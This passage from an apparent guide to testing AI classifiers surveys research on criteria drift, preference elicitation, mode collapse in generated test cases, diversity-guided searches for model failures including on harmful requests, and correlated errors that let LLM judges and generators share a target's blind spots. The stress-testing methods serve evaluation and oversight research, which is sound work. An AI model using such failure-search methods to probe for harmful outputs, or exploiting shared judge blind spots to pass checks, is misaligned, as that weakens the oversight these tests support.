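Five of the nine participants changed their criteria while grading, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift. They added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output and also reinterpreted the criteria they already had. Two people began by rejecting any list that contained something other than a proper noun. After seeing more of GPT-3.5's lists, they decided that only most of the entities had to be proper nouns. Another participant, who said "I think it's hard to know until you see it," noticed that GPT-3.5 sometimes turned "#Nike" into "Nike" and had to consider whether that broke the rule about hashtags.

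The change from "all" to "most" could be a sensible correction to a rule that was too strict. But the participants might have got used to GPT-3.5's mistakes. If an owner's boundary moves towards the target's for that reason, the measured error rate falls even though the target hasn't improved.

One participant had the opposite problem. They twice marked an output as bad to stay consistent with their earlier grades, even though they did not believe it was bad, so those labels reflected a standard they no longer held.

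Grading a few outputs before choosing criteria seems to help. The two people who did this found it very useful, and someone who hadn't done so said everyone should have to look at 20 examples first. Even so, people who graded first still refined their criteria later.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have settled the participants' criteria, because the criteria changed in response to the outputs and new outputs keep arriving. They compare this to courts, which never completely settle what the law covers. This is plausible, but the study can't establish it, because nobody graded for long and most participants were judging a task that the researchers had supplied. They had little reason to hold firm views about entities in tweets, whereas a manager who has handled refunds for ten years may have more stable criteria for them.

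### Drawing out a view by asking

When an owner has a view but hasn't stated it, a language model can try to draw it out. In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 interview people for five minutes in one of three ways: it made up cases for them to label, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open questions. Other participants instead wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. GPT-4 then used the transcript or paragraph to predict how each person would label new cases.

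The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of method and topic. The topics were which articles a person would want to read, when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept. For articles, the researchers also tried having people label existing examples.

The score compared the probability GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer with the probability it gave before it knew anything about the person. The interviews beat the written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons on this score, and in seven of ten on a version that also rewarded learning quickly. For email addresses, made-up cases were the only interview method that gave a statistically significant improvement over knowing nothing. Made-up cases suit this subject because few people think about an address like "user.name+alias@example.co.uk" until they see one.

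The written paragraphs about email made GPT-4's predictions slightly worse than they were with no information. One person wrote that an address should end in .com or .co.uk, then accepted "user@domain.edu". This person had probably been willing to accept .edu all along and forgot to mention it. A system like AgentPolicyForge, which takes its labels from a written rule, would count the target as wrong for accepting the address, even though the person who wrote the rule would accept it.

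Questions meant to uncover a person's views can also prompt new ones. When GPT-4 asked one participant whether to limit the length of email addresses, the participant said the username and the domain should each be limited to 128 characters. The internet's mail standard already limits the username to 64, so the participant may have made up the number on the spot.

To check whether the interviews had changed people's judgements, Li and colleagues compared how often people said yes to each test question after an interview and after writing a paragraph, and found no shift. This is only mildly reassuring, because with about 25 people writing paragraphs on each subject, chance alone could easily move the result for an evenly divided question by ten percentage points. The interviews might also have made some people stricter and others more lenient, and the averages would not show this.

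A model can't easily replace the person being interviewed. The researchers had GPT-4 play invented people with different backgrounds, and it imitated real participants well on questions about articles and email addresses but not on questions about stealing bread.

### Repairing a difference from both sides

In these interviews, the model learns and the person's preferences are supposed to stay the same. Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2026), in *Alignment Games*, describe a process in which either side may change. In their main example, someone asks for a poster that is "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The AI adds bright colours and cartoons, but the person wanted bold shapes and less text, which is also a reasonable reading of the request.

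They represent each side's interpretation as a "frame", which lists what the person or system treats as relevant to the task. The difference between two frames i and j for a task T has seven parts:

Δ_T(F_i, F_j) = (Δ_A, Δ_V, Δ_R, Δ_C, Δ_O, Δ_W, Δ_CF).

These are differences in the attributes considered, their preferred values, the relations between them, the constraints, the aims, the weight given to each concern, and the broader framing. In the kettle case, the model might consider only whether the customer switched it on, while the manager considers whether the shop can resell it, which is a difference in attributes, Δ_A. If both consider resale but the model cares more about preventing fraud, the difference is in weights, Δ_W. The refusal is the same in both cases, but telling the model to consider resale would fix only the difference in attributes.

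An alignment game is a series of attempts to find and repair such differences:

1. A surprising decision or remark suggests that the two sides understand the concept differently.
2. One side makes a move, such as giving an example or counterexample, asking about two alternatives, or changing a priority.
3. The other side accepts the move, rejects it or proposes something else.
4. One or both revise their interpretation and check whether the problem remains.
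5. They repeat this until the remaining differences no longer matter for the task, or they give up or postpone the question.

The manager might start with the kettle as an example of an item that is still unused. The generator could then propose earphones that a customer tried on once. If the manager refuses those because the shop can't resell them, that shows resale matters more than whether the customer switched the item on. The model can then apply this to a new case, such as a lamp.

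The stopping rule helps an unsure owner because they don't have to decide every case. If the shop doesn't sell earphones, the manager can leave open which side of the boundary they fall on.

Subramonyam and colleagues haven't tested the framework with users. They developed it over more than 200 hours of discussion and applied it to problems that earlier studies had reported in three existing systems. They also acknowledge that a frame presented by an AI may not reflect what drives its output. The models in Mayne and colleagues' study couldn't reliably predict their own decisions, which is a good reason to worry about this. An owner should therefore confirm a repair by running new cases through the target, even if the explanation sounds right.

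### When one label isn't enough

Sometimes owners agree on the wording of a rule but disagree about what it means. Everyone who did the standard task in Shankar and colleagues' study wanted no entities with hashtags. One participant meant that if a tweet contained "#Nike", Nike should be left off the list. Another wanted Nike on the list, but without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which looked for the symbol in the output, so it suited only the second participant.

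The tester can preserve such disagreements by recording a distribution of labels. Let p be the share of owners who would call a comment toxic. If p is 0.6, the target's decision differs from 40% of the owners' labels if it removes the comment and from 60% if it keeps it. At least 40% disagreement is unavoidable, so keeping the comment adds 20 avoidable percentage points. In general, choosing the minority label adds |2p − 1| to the disagreement. A tester looking for errors should start with comments for which this number is large.

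Substantial disagreement may be normal. Li and colleagues used entropy to measure how evenly people split on their test questions, with 0 bits meaning everyone agrees and 1 bit meaning an even split. The average was 0.77 bits, about the entropy of a 77-to-23 split.

Estimating a distribution takes many labels, and the result can hide the reason for a split. With only ten people, a true split of 60 to 40 is hard to tell from an even one. An even split could mean that half the owners are sure the comment is toxic and half are sure it isn't, or that all of them are torn. The tester can distinguish these cases by asking the same ten people again a few weeks later. Nobody will change their answer if they are all sure, but about five will if each person is answering at random. If the owners firmly disagree, someone with authority needs to choose between their views, whereas owners who are torn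 may just need a clearer rule.

The target can also abstain by referring hard cases to a person. Suppose a wrong decision has a loss of 1 and a referral has a loss of c, and let q be the probability that the comment is toxic by the standard the owner finally adopts. The expected loss from deciding without help is at least the smaller of q and 1 − q, so referral is better when that smaller value exceeds c. If c is 0.2, the target should refer comments with q between 0.2 and 0.8.

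If the model can refer unclear cases, the tester has two boundaries to check, one between "toxic" and "refer" and one between "refer" and "acceptable". The model makes an error if it confidently answers a case that the owner wanted to see, even if the owner would have given the same answer. But owners can overuse referral to avoid deciding, which leaves the people who receive the cases with no rule to follow.

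Writing precedents makes the owner decide and record why. An entry for the kettle might say that the shop paid because it could still sell the kettle as new. That reason is more helpful than the label "approve" when the owner considers lamps and toasters. Subramonyam and colleagues suggest that people could reuse successful repairs as precedents instead of negotiating a concept from scratch every time.

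Owners also need a way to overrule precedents, or they will end up like the participant who kept giving bad grades to stay consistent. When they overrule one, they should relabel the earlier cases that relied on it. Otherwise, the target may train on both the old rule and the new one.

### Can the test cases move the owner's boundary?

They probably can, because people judge a case partly by what else they have seen. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) showed people a series of dots ranging from blue to purple. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue. Similarly, when clear examples of threatening faces or unethical requests became rare, people started to include milder ones. Warning people about the effect or paying them to resist it didn't prevent it.

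For the ethical judgements, the researchers used hundreds of mock research proposals that independent raters had scored from ethical to unethical. Scientific American also describes a version of the dot experiment in which people's concept of blue contracted.

A search for a classifier's mistakes changes the mix of cases in much the same way. The owner may see a lot of open abuse in early rounds, but once the target handles it correctly, a search like CoDev's mostly stops showing it and shows milder comments instead. The owner might then start calling "The Church's rules on divorce are cruel" toxic, which would look like a newly discovered error by the target. The experiments didn't involve content moderation, so the size of the effect there is uncertain, but the tester can measure it by including the same twenty comments, from harmless to abusive, near the start and again near the end. If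 the owner labels more of them toxic the second time, the boundary has moved. Giving a second person the cases in a different order can show whether the order caused the shift.

The wording of a case can influence the owner's decision too. "The customer tested the kettle" and "the customer used the kettle once" can describe the same act, but only the second contains the word that the refund rule depends on. A generator that always writes "used" will tend to get refusals. The tester can have it write both versions and show each to different staff. If their decisions depend on the verb, the shop still has to decide what "unused" means.

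## Why do generated cases crowd into a few regions?

Generated cases crowd together mainly because the training that makes a language model a useful assistant also makes it favour a few typical outputs. Researchers call this mode collapse, after the mode, the most common value in a distribution. The paper on *SimpleStrat*, a remedy for the problem, describes a model that chose rock 99 times out of 100 when playing rock, paper, scissors. Any single answer is fine, so the problem appears only when someone needs many different ones, as a tester does.

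Longer texts show the same pattern. For *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four of the smaller models available in April 2026, using plain prompts such as "Write a story". Just over half of the stories contained a lighthouse, and 88.3% contained at least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "Mara" and "clockmaker".

The similar term "model collapse" refers to the gradual loss of rare content over several rounds of training, when each new model is trained on the previous model's output. Mode collapse affects a single model whose training has finished. Lingo and Chhajer (2026) draw this distinction in *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*. They had GPT-5 mini write 200 batches of five exam questions without seeing the questions from earlier batches. In the last 50 batches, 34% of the questions were near-duplicates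 of questions from the first 50 batches. The figure was only 4% for ideas about sustainable packaging, so the severity depends a lot on the subject.

### What repetition costs a tester

Suppose the target mislabels 1 in 200 of the comments in the owner's range, as in the earlier example of random sampling, but collapse means that only 1 in 2,000 generated comments falls in that region. The chance that 200 generated comments all miss it is

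(1,999/2,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90,

compared with 0.37 at the original rate. For a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the owner would have to label 5,990 comments instead of 598.

Collapse can also help the tester. If the generator mostly produces comments that the target gets wrong, the tester will find the first error almost immediately, but most later errors will repeat it.

Repetition also makes a clean result look more convincing than it is. If the target labels 200 independent comments correctly, the owner can be 95% confident that its error rate on comments of that sort is below 1.5%. But if the 200 comments are 20 ideas in ten wordings each, and the target always treats the ten wordings alike, the owner has in effect run only 20 tests. The owner can then be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 14%.

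### Counting ideas instead of cases

To see how repetitive a set of cases is, a tester can sort it into categories and calculate the effective number of categories. If pᵢ is the share of cases in category i, the entropy of the set is

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

and the effective number is e^H. With k equally common categories, H is ln k and the effective number is k. If one category has 80% of the cases and four others have 5% each, then

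H = −0.8 ln 0.8 − 4 × 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.78,

and e^0.78 is about 2.2. There are five categories, but the set is only about as varied as one with 2.2 equal categories.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) uses a related measure, the chance that two randomly drawn outputs are the same. Here the chance that two cases share a category is 0.8² + 4 × 0.05² = 0.65. Its inverse gives an effective number of only 1.5, because rare categories affect this measure less than they affect the entropy version. The entropy version is usually better for testing, since random sampling is likely to miss rare categories. But even the entropy version changes by less than 1% if the generator stops producing a category with 0.1% of the cases, and that category might contain every error.

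The result also depends on what counts as a category. "Catholics are thick", "You'd struggle to find a clever Catholic" and "Nobody ever accused a Catholic of thinking" all express the same insult, but they have few words in common, so a measure of wording would count them as varied. If the target detects insults to a group's intelligence, it will probably flag all three, and the second and third tests add little.

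### Where the narrowing comes from

A base model is a language model trained to predict text from a huge collection of documents. Post-training turns it into an assistant, and usually includes training on example answers, training on pairs of answers where one is marked as better, and reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame part of the narrowing on the people who rate the answers. Psychologists have long found that people prefer what is familiar and easy to read. If raters choose the more typical of two equally good answers, the model learns to be typical. To test this, the researchers took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct, and compared each answer's rating for helpfulness with its probability under a base model. They assumed that

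rating = true quality + α × log(probability) + noise.

If raters had no preference for typical text, α would be zero. The estimates were 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, both far too large to be due to chance.

A small preference like this can have a large effect. Preference training usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the base model. Among equally good answers, the best the trained model can do under this objective is to produce each one in proportion to

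(base model's share)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

Suppose the base model writes one kind of comment 50% of the time and four other kinds 12.5% of the time each. The effective number of kinds is then 4. If α equals β, then γ is 2, and squaring and rescaling the shares gives 80% for the most common kind and 5% for each of the others. The effective number falls to 2.2, even though all five kinds are equally good. With γ = 3, the most common kind would make up 94% of the output.

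The data support a preference for typical text, but part of that preference may be for clear writing. A base model may well give the clearer of two equally correct answers a higher probability. A preference for typical text also doesn't easily explain the lighthouses or the name "Elias", which appears about 900 times as often in the stories Hamilton and Mimno collected as in contemporary novels and is also rare on the web.

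Hamilton and Mimno looked for another source in the training data of Olmo 3, which its developers have published. Fewer than 4% of the 78,958 stories used in post-training contained any of the eleven words. The share was 3.0% in the example answers, 8.0% in the preference data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data. They conclude that a few examples can have a disproportionate influence when combined with strong training methods. They suspect that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are common in the other stories, and so toward the lighthouse stories. Nobody has retrained Olmo without the lighthouse stories to test this explanation.

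Other researchers blame the mathematical objective. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward pushes a model towards a few outcomes, and that the penalty for moving away from the original model only counteracts this. In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that with commonly used settings, even the penalised objective favours concentrated output. Its best solution multiplies the original model's probability for each answer by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. With β = 0.1, if one answer's reward is 0.2 higher than another's, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e² ≈ 7.4. Answers with equal rewards keep their original proportions, so a good answer that was rare stays rare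 compared with equally good common ones.

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) provides the best evidence on when the narrowing happens. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, saved at different stages, on 15 tasks. Each version produced 16 outputs per prompt. They measured how much the outputs differed in meaning using embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The table shows the average change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

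| Version of Olmo 3 | Example answers | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons before answering | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning only | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The version that reasons before answering lost most of its diversity before any preference training, so raters' tastes can't be the only cause. Its example answers came from two other models, while the other version's came from a wider range of sources. This suggests that narrow examples cause much of the loss, although the two sets of training data also differed in other ways. The 93% in the last row shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always cause severe collapse, even though its ideal solution would, in theory, have little diversity.

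Some of the lost variety was in incorrect answers. On one set of programming tasks, the loss of variety among correct answers was 38% as large as the total loss, so most of the narrowing there came from making fewer mistakes. On tasks with strict formatting instructions, it was 83% as large. A tester doesn't want the invalid cases back, so restoring all of a base model's diversity is the wrong goal.

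The study also shows that varied wording can hide similarity in meaning. When Olmo's reasoning version wrote stories, its score for varied phrasing rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while the average difference in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An LLM judge still preferred its stories to the base model's in over 97% of comparisons, so developers who judge outputs one at a time would see the improvement but miss the loss of variety in meaning.

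### Do different models crowd into the same regions?

Using several generators may not solve much of the problem, because different models can favour similar outputs. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers per model to each of 100 open-ended requests. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8, where 1 means identical embeddings. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models produced the same motto for a social media page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself."

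The study's best-known example was a request for a metaphor about time. On a two-dimensional chart, the answers from 25 models formed two clusters, one about rivers and one about weavers.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues showed in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026) that this example was weak. They repeated the request with 15 newer models and had a language model note what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 answers and a weaver in 13.6%, alongside many rarer comparisons. Jiang and colleagues had also shared answers from 43 models with them, and rivers appeared in 90.2% of those and weaving in only 3.3%. So there was one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, not two clusters. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

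The effective number of metaphors was 6.2 when the count included every metaphor from answers that offered several, but 1.9 among answers that committed to a single one. A tester who asks for one case at a time would get a number closer to 1.9.

Schaeffer and colleagues' more important criticism is that Jiang and colleagues used pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which typically score about 0.11, as the baseline for their similarity scores. Two answers to the same request share a topic, a length and a tone, even if their ideas are different. Schaeffer and colleagues found that pairs of answers to the same request with different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and one comparing it to a thief, typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them score above 0.8.

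That still leaves something to explain, because in one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments 61.2% of the pairs scored above 0.8, two to three times as many. Schaeffer and colleagues quote one version of *Artificial Hivemind*, but another version is more cautious and calls the comparison with unrelated requests "not a matched baseline".

Neither team had a usable set of human answers for comparison. Human writers might also repeat themselves, since people have compared time to a river for thousands of years. *We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) collected answers from both people and language models on standard creativity tests. Answers from different models resembled one another much more than people's answers did, even after the researchers controlled for the structure of the answers. The convergence is therefore probably real but smaller than Jiang and colleagues'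 scores first suggested.

None of these studies had models write test cases, but a tester who adds a second generator should still check how many new ideas it contributes. Overlap between generators also matters when comparing targets, because a narrow set of tests may favour models that resemble the generator.

### Which remedies help to find errors?

For most remedies, researchers have shown only that the generated text becomes more varied. The main exceptions are attribute lists and searches that reward novelty, which researchers have tested on finding a target model's failures.

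The easiest approach is to change the prompt, but researchers disagree about how much this can achieve. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* found that simple changes to prompts and sampling settings were not enough. Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that changes made when the model is used can't solve the problem alone, but the only such change they examined closely was switching off Olmo's written reasoning.

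#### Asking for several cases at once

In verbalized sampling, the tester asks the model for several outputs at once, with a probability for each. For example, a prompt might ask for five comments that are hard to classify, each with a probability below 10%. Zhang and colleagues argue that asking for one joke produces the model's most likely joke, while asking for a distribution of jokes draws on the wider range the model learned in pretraining.

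In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. With one post-trained model, ordinary prompts for poems kept 23.8% of the base model's diversity, while verbalized sampling kept 66.8%. Other models trained on maths problems produced this way had an average test score of 36.1%, compared with 30.6% for problems requested one at a time and 34.3% for problems requested in plain lists.

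Adding probabilities to a plain list increased variety only slightly for jokes, but more for poems. People rated variety on a scale from 1 to 4. Jokes requested one at a time scored 1.83, jokes requested as a list scored 2.93, and jokes from verbalized sampling, which adds the probabilities, scored 3.01. The corresponding scores for poems were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that stating probabilities helped little on simple questions with many correct answers. GPT-4o covered 92.8% of the possibilities when it just listed up to 100 answers, and 87.2% when it also stated probabilities. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 93.8%. A tester should therefore try a plain list first.

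Prompts that ask for originality can produce new wording without many new ideas. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, the embeddings of all the models' answers spread out in nearly three times as many directions. But when a language model sorted the answers by their main idea, the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be due to chance. The most common idea became less dominant, but the sorting model also left more answers unclassified. Embeddings measure variety better than word counts do, but a wider spread can still reflect differences in style rather than in ideas.

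#### Remembering earlier cases

A generator that starts each batch without a record of earlier ones can't avoid repeating itself. Lingo and Chhajer store every accepted output and reject any new one whose similarity to a stored output exceeds 0.85. Their system also shows the generator its recent ideas and the categories it has underused, and discards ideas that the generator rates as obvious.

This lowered the share of near-duplicate exam questions from 34% to 0%. But the researchers defined near-duplicates using the filter's own threshold of 0.85, so the filter almost guaranteed that result. Counting clusters of packaging ideas is more informative. The full system produced 17 or 18 clusters in each of three runs, while unassisted prompting produced between 2 and 17. The filter alone produced 9 in a single run, which suggests that the generator also needs to be steered toward new regions.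 However, the comparison depends on the minimum cluster size. When the researchers allowed smaller clusters, unassisted prompting had more of them.

Such a filter could harm boundary testing. "Count the chairs when the Catholics leave" and "Count the spoons when the Catholics leave" differ by one word, so their embeddings are probably very similar. The filter might reject the second comment as a duplicate, even though the edit changes the owner's label but not the target's. A tester who uses a memory should apply the filter only to the comments they start from, not to deliberate edits of them.

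#### Fine-tuning on real examples

The generator can also learn from what people write. Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four small models on answers to social surveys and on people's solutions to programming problems. To measure repetitiveness, they divided the chance that two of a model's outputs match by the chance that two people's responses match, so a ratio above 1 means the model is more repetitive than people. For programs, they measured similarity instead of exact matches.

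Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had typical ratios of 1.6 to 2.9 on the surveys. On the programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than people. After fine-tuning on enough examples, all four models had ratios close to 1 on the surveys, and their ratios on the programming problems moved towards 1 from above and below.

This is good evidence that mode collapse isn't permanent, but fine-tuning has limited value for finding rare errors. Even if it worked perfectly, the generator would produce each kind of comment only as often as people do, which would restore the rate of 1 in 200 but not improve on it. Fine-tuning also requires many real examples, which the owner of a new concept may not have.

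#### Lists of attributes and searches for novelty

Another way to force variety is to choose the contents of each case before the generator writes it. For a navigation assistant, a program might choose "bar", "Italian", "rated at least 4" and "polite", then have the generator turn these into a request. *SimpleStrat*, which also divides the possibilities into groups before sampling, covered up to five times as many correct answers to questions with many answers, though this result is about variety rather than errors.

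Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, tested attribute lists on finding failures. Their targets were general language models faced with harmful requests, two navigation assistants and two assistants that control a car's windows, lights and heating. They compared three main ways of choosing the attributes:

- Random draws pick each combination without regard to earlier results.
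- The failure search recombines the attributes of the tests on which the target did worst.
- The novelty search does the same but also rewards tests that differ from failures it has already found. It regularly replaces tests that the target passed with new combinations, choosing the most unfamiliar of several random candidates.

The researchers pooled the failures from all methods and grouped similar ones into clusters. To compare coverage fairly, they took the same number of failures from each method and counted how many clusters they fell into. The table shows averages for two of the five sets of tests, with two hours of testing per run.

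| Method | Failures, harmful requests | Coverage, harmful requests | Failures, open-source navigation | Coverage, open-source navigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 77 | 65% | 50 | 82% |
| Failure search | 207 | 50% | 136 | 75% |
| Novelty search | 120 | 58% | 91 | 86% |

Across all five sets, average coverage was 72% for the failure search and 78% for both the novelty search and random draws. Rewarding novelty therefore undid the narrowing caused by the failure search, but on average it didn't reach more kinds of failure than random draws from a good list. It did usually find more failures than random draws in the same time.

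On harmful requests, the failure search found 207 failures and random draws found 77. Because the comparison uses equal samples, it discards most of the search's failures, and all 207 may well have reached more clusters than the 77 did. The comparison shows how varied each method's failures are in samples of equal size, which is useful if a person has time to read only fifty, but it doesn't show which method finds the most kinds of failure in two hours.

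The list of attributes may matter more than how one draws from it. ASTRAL, an older method with a shorter list, covered 48% of the clusters on harmful requests, while random draws from the longer list covered 65%. The methods differed in other ways too, so the longer list may not explain the whole gap. Some of the failures were probably mistakes by the LLM judge, whose F1 score was 0.79 for harmful requests and 0.71 for navigation.

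*ProbeLLM* (2026), another automated search for failures, found many more failure clusters than existing benchmarks had, and most of its clusters were new. But fixed benchmarks are easy to beat because they don't adapt to the target model.

In Sorokin and colleagues' study, the clusters contain only failures that at least one method found, so 78% coverage may represent a smaller share of all the ways the target can fail. Nearly all the methods drew on the same attributes, so every method could have missed a kind of case that nobody thought to list, and the total would then omit it too.

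## What happens when generator and target make the same mistakes?

The target appears to pass, so nobody looks at the case again. Take the comment "Count the spoons when the Catholics leave", which the owner calls toxic but which the target and the generator both call acceptable. The mistake can escape a test in three ways:

- The case is missing. A tester asks for toxic comments that the target might overlook, and the generator writes only open insults because it doesn't treat insinuations as abuse.
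- The label is wrong. The generator offers the spoons comment as an example of a harmless remark, and the target agrees.
- The grade is wrong. The target explains why it would leave the comment up, and an LLM judge with the same blind spot accepts the explanation.

An owner who reviews some of the apparent passes can catch wrong labels and wrong grades. A missing case leaves nothing to review.

### Do models do better on tests they wrote?

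Models usually score higher on tests they wrote themselves, mainly because of wrong labels in those tests. In *SILENCER*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven language models write tests of mathematics and language understanding, then had every model take every test. To adjust for test difficulty, they divided each model's score by the average score of a group of reference models. They then subtracted the same ratio for an established test written by people. The result, the model's self-bias, averaged 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. If the reference models score 70% on average, a self-bias of 0.103 equals an advantage of about seven percentage points.

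The researchers also had each model supply only one ingredient of the test at a time.

| What the model supplied | Its advantage, mathematics | Its advantage, language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Only the labels | 0.092 | 0.055 |
| Only the choice of questions | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Only the wording | 0.021 | 0.006 |

The effects of labels, question choice and wording overlap, so they don't add up to the total. Labels matter most because a model that mislabels a question tends to give the same wrong answer when tested on it. The choice of questions has an effect because a generator that sticks to subjects it knows well leaves others out. Familiar wording only makes a question easier to understand.

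Missing cases may matter more than these figures suggest, because they barely change an average score. If a generator leaves out a kind of comment that makes up 1% of the concept, and the target gets all of those comments wrong, the target's score rises by only about one percentage point, but the owner may still care a lot about those comments. Yuan and colleagues also used OpenAI's o3-mini instead of people to label the models' questions, so the second row would not show any mistake that o3-mini shared with the generator.

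Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, separated the effects of writing tests from those of grading them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts in Bemba, Aymara, Luo and Kurdish, languages with relatively little training data, and all three models translated every text into English. An independent program scored the translations in one version, and the model that wrote the texts graded them in the other. The researchers ranked the models by score and measured how much higher each model ranked on the test it wrote than on the other two models' tests.

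| Model | Advantage when it only wrote the test | Advantage when it also graded |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.12 places | 0.26 places |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 places | 0.29 places |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.09 places | 0.55 places |

When a model both wrote the source texts and graded the translations, its own translations ranked first on average. Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. Grading added to the advantage of all three models, but the two effects don't simply add up. When GPT-4.1 only graded translations of texts written by people, its advantage was 0.44 places, more than when it did both jobs.

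Another of their experiments suggests that generators avoid cases they can't handle. When Gemini had to supply a reference translation with each Bemba text, its texts became much easier for it to translate, and its error score fell from 8.49 to 2.73. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude fell too, but only from 5.33 to 4.76 and from 4.07 to 3.89. A tester can reduce this effect, but not remove it entirely, by asking for inputs first and for labels in a separate conversation. All three models still had an advantage on Bemba and Aymara texts that they wrote without translations.

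The advantage was much smaller when the models wrote in English, at no more than 0.15 places. Xu and colleagues attribute this to more varied writing in English, since models that are weak in a language repeat a few patterns of their own. English tests may therefore be less biased towards the model that wrote them. But the researchers chose low-resource languages partly because leading models score almost perfectly in other languages, which makes any bias hard to measure.

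### Tests that repeat a program's mistakes

In software, a model's tests can fail correct programs more often than they fail the model's own faulty ones. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), four models wrote tests from a specification alone. The researchers ran the tests on a correct human-written program and on wrong programs written by the same model. Ideally, both columns of the table would show 100%.

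| Model | Wrong programs that failed | Correct programs that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 13% | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 | 51% | 30% |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 36% |
| GLM-5.2 | 84% | 42% |

Fable 5's tests let through most of its own wrong programs but only about half of the correct ones. The most likely explanation is that it misread the specification in the same way when writing the programs and the tests. However, its wrong programs came from only seven projects, and the true failure rate could be anywhere from 1% to 29%. It's also unclear from the study whether the tests lacked a case or had a wrong label, because either can let a faulty program pass.

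Models can also copy a mistake from what they have just read. *On the risk of coding before testing* (2026) found that when a model writes tests after seeing faulty code, the tests often treat the faults as correct behaviour and catch far fewer faults than tests written independently. This kind of copying produces wrong labels, so a tester should hide the target's verdict from any model that labels or grades a case. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that giving the tests to a second agent helps only if that agent doesn't pick up the first one's misunderstanding from its code or explanations. The paper leaves open whether the second agent should also run on a different model.

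### How alike are different models' mistakes?

Different models make the same mistakes much more often than they would by chance. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong answers would give 33%. The researchers found a similar pattern among 349 models on another set of questions. When both were wrong, models from the same company agreed more often, and so did accurate models from different companies.

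Some of this agreement must come from the questions, because one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. This measure also doesn't work for a concept with only two labels. If the owner calls a comment toxic and two models are both wrong, both must have called it acceptable. For such concepts, the useful measure is how often both models are wrong about the same case.

Accurate models agree on most cases, so a high rate of agreement doesn't show that they make the same mistakes. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on 82% of two-label cases even if their mistakes are independent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore measure similarity with the same correction for chance that Mancoridis and Hitzig used. If the two models agree on 88.5% of cases, their similarity is (0.885 − 0.82) / (1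 − 0.82) ≈ 0.36. The full measure also uses the probabilities that models assign to each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes.

That trend doesn't hold for every kind of mistake. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a programming problem on which 254 solutions were too slow for the same reason. Four models wrote 209 of them, and the strongest models never made the mistake. Better models may share fewer simple errors but still share difficult ones.

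Both teams also studied errors in grading. In Goel and colleagues' study, nine judges marked written answers without seeing the correct ones, and favoured models similar to themselves even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%). Kim and colleagues found that judges overrate less accurate models because they accept the wrong answers they share. They also underrate more accurate models because they reject correct answers to questions they would have got wrong.

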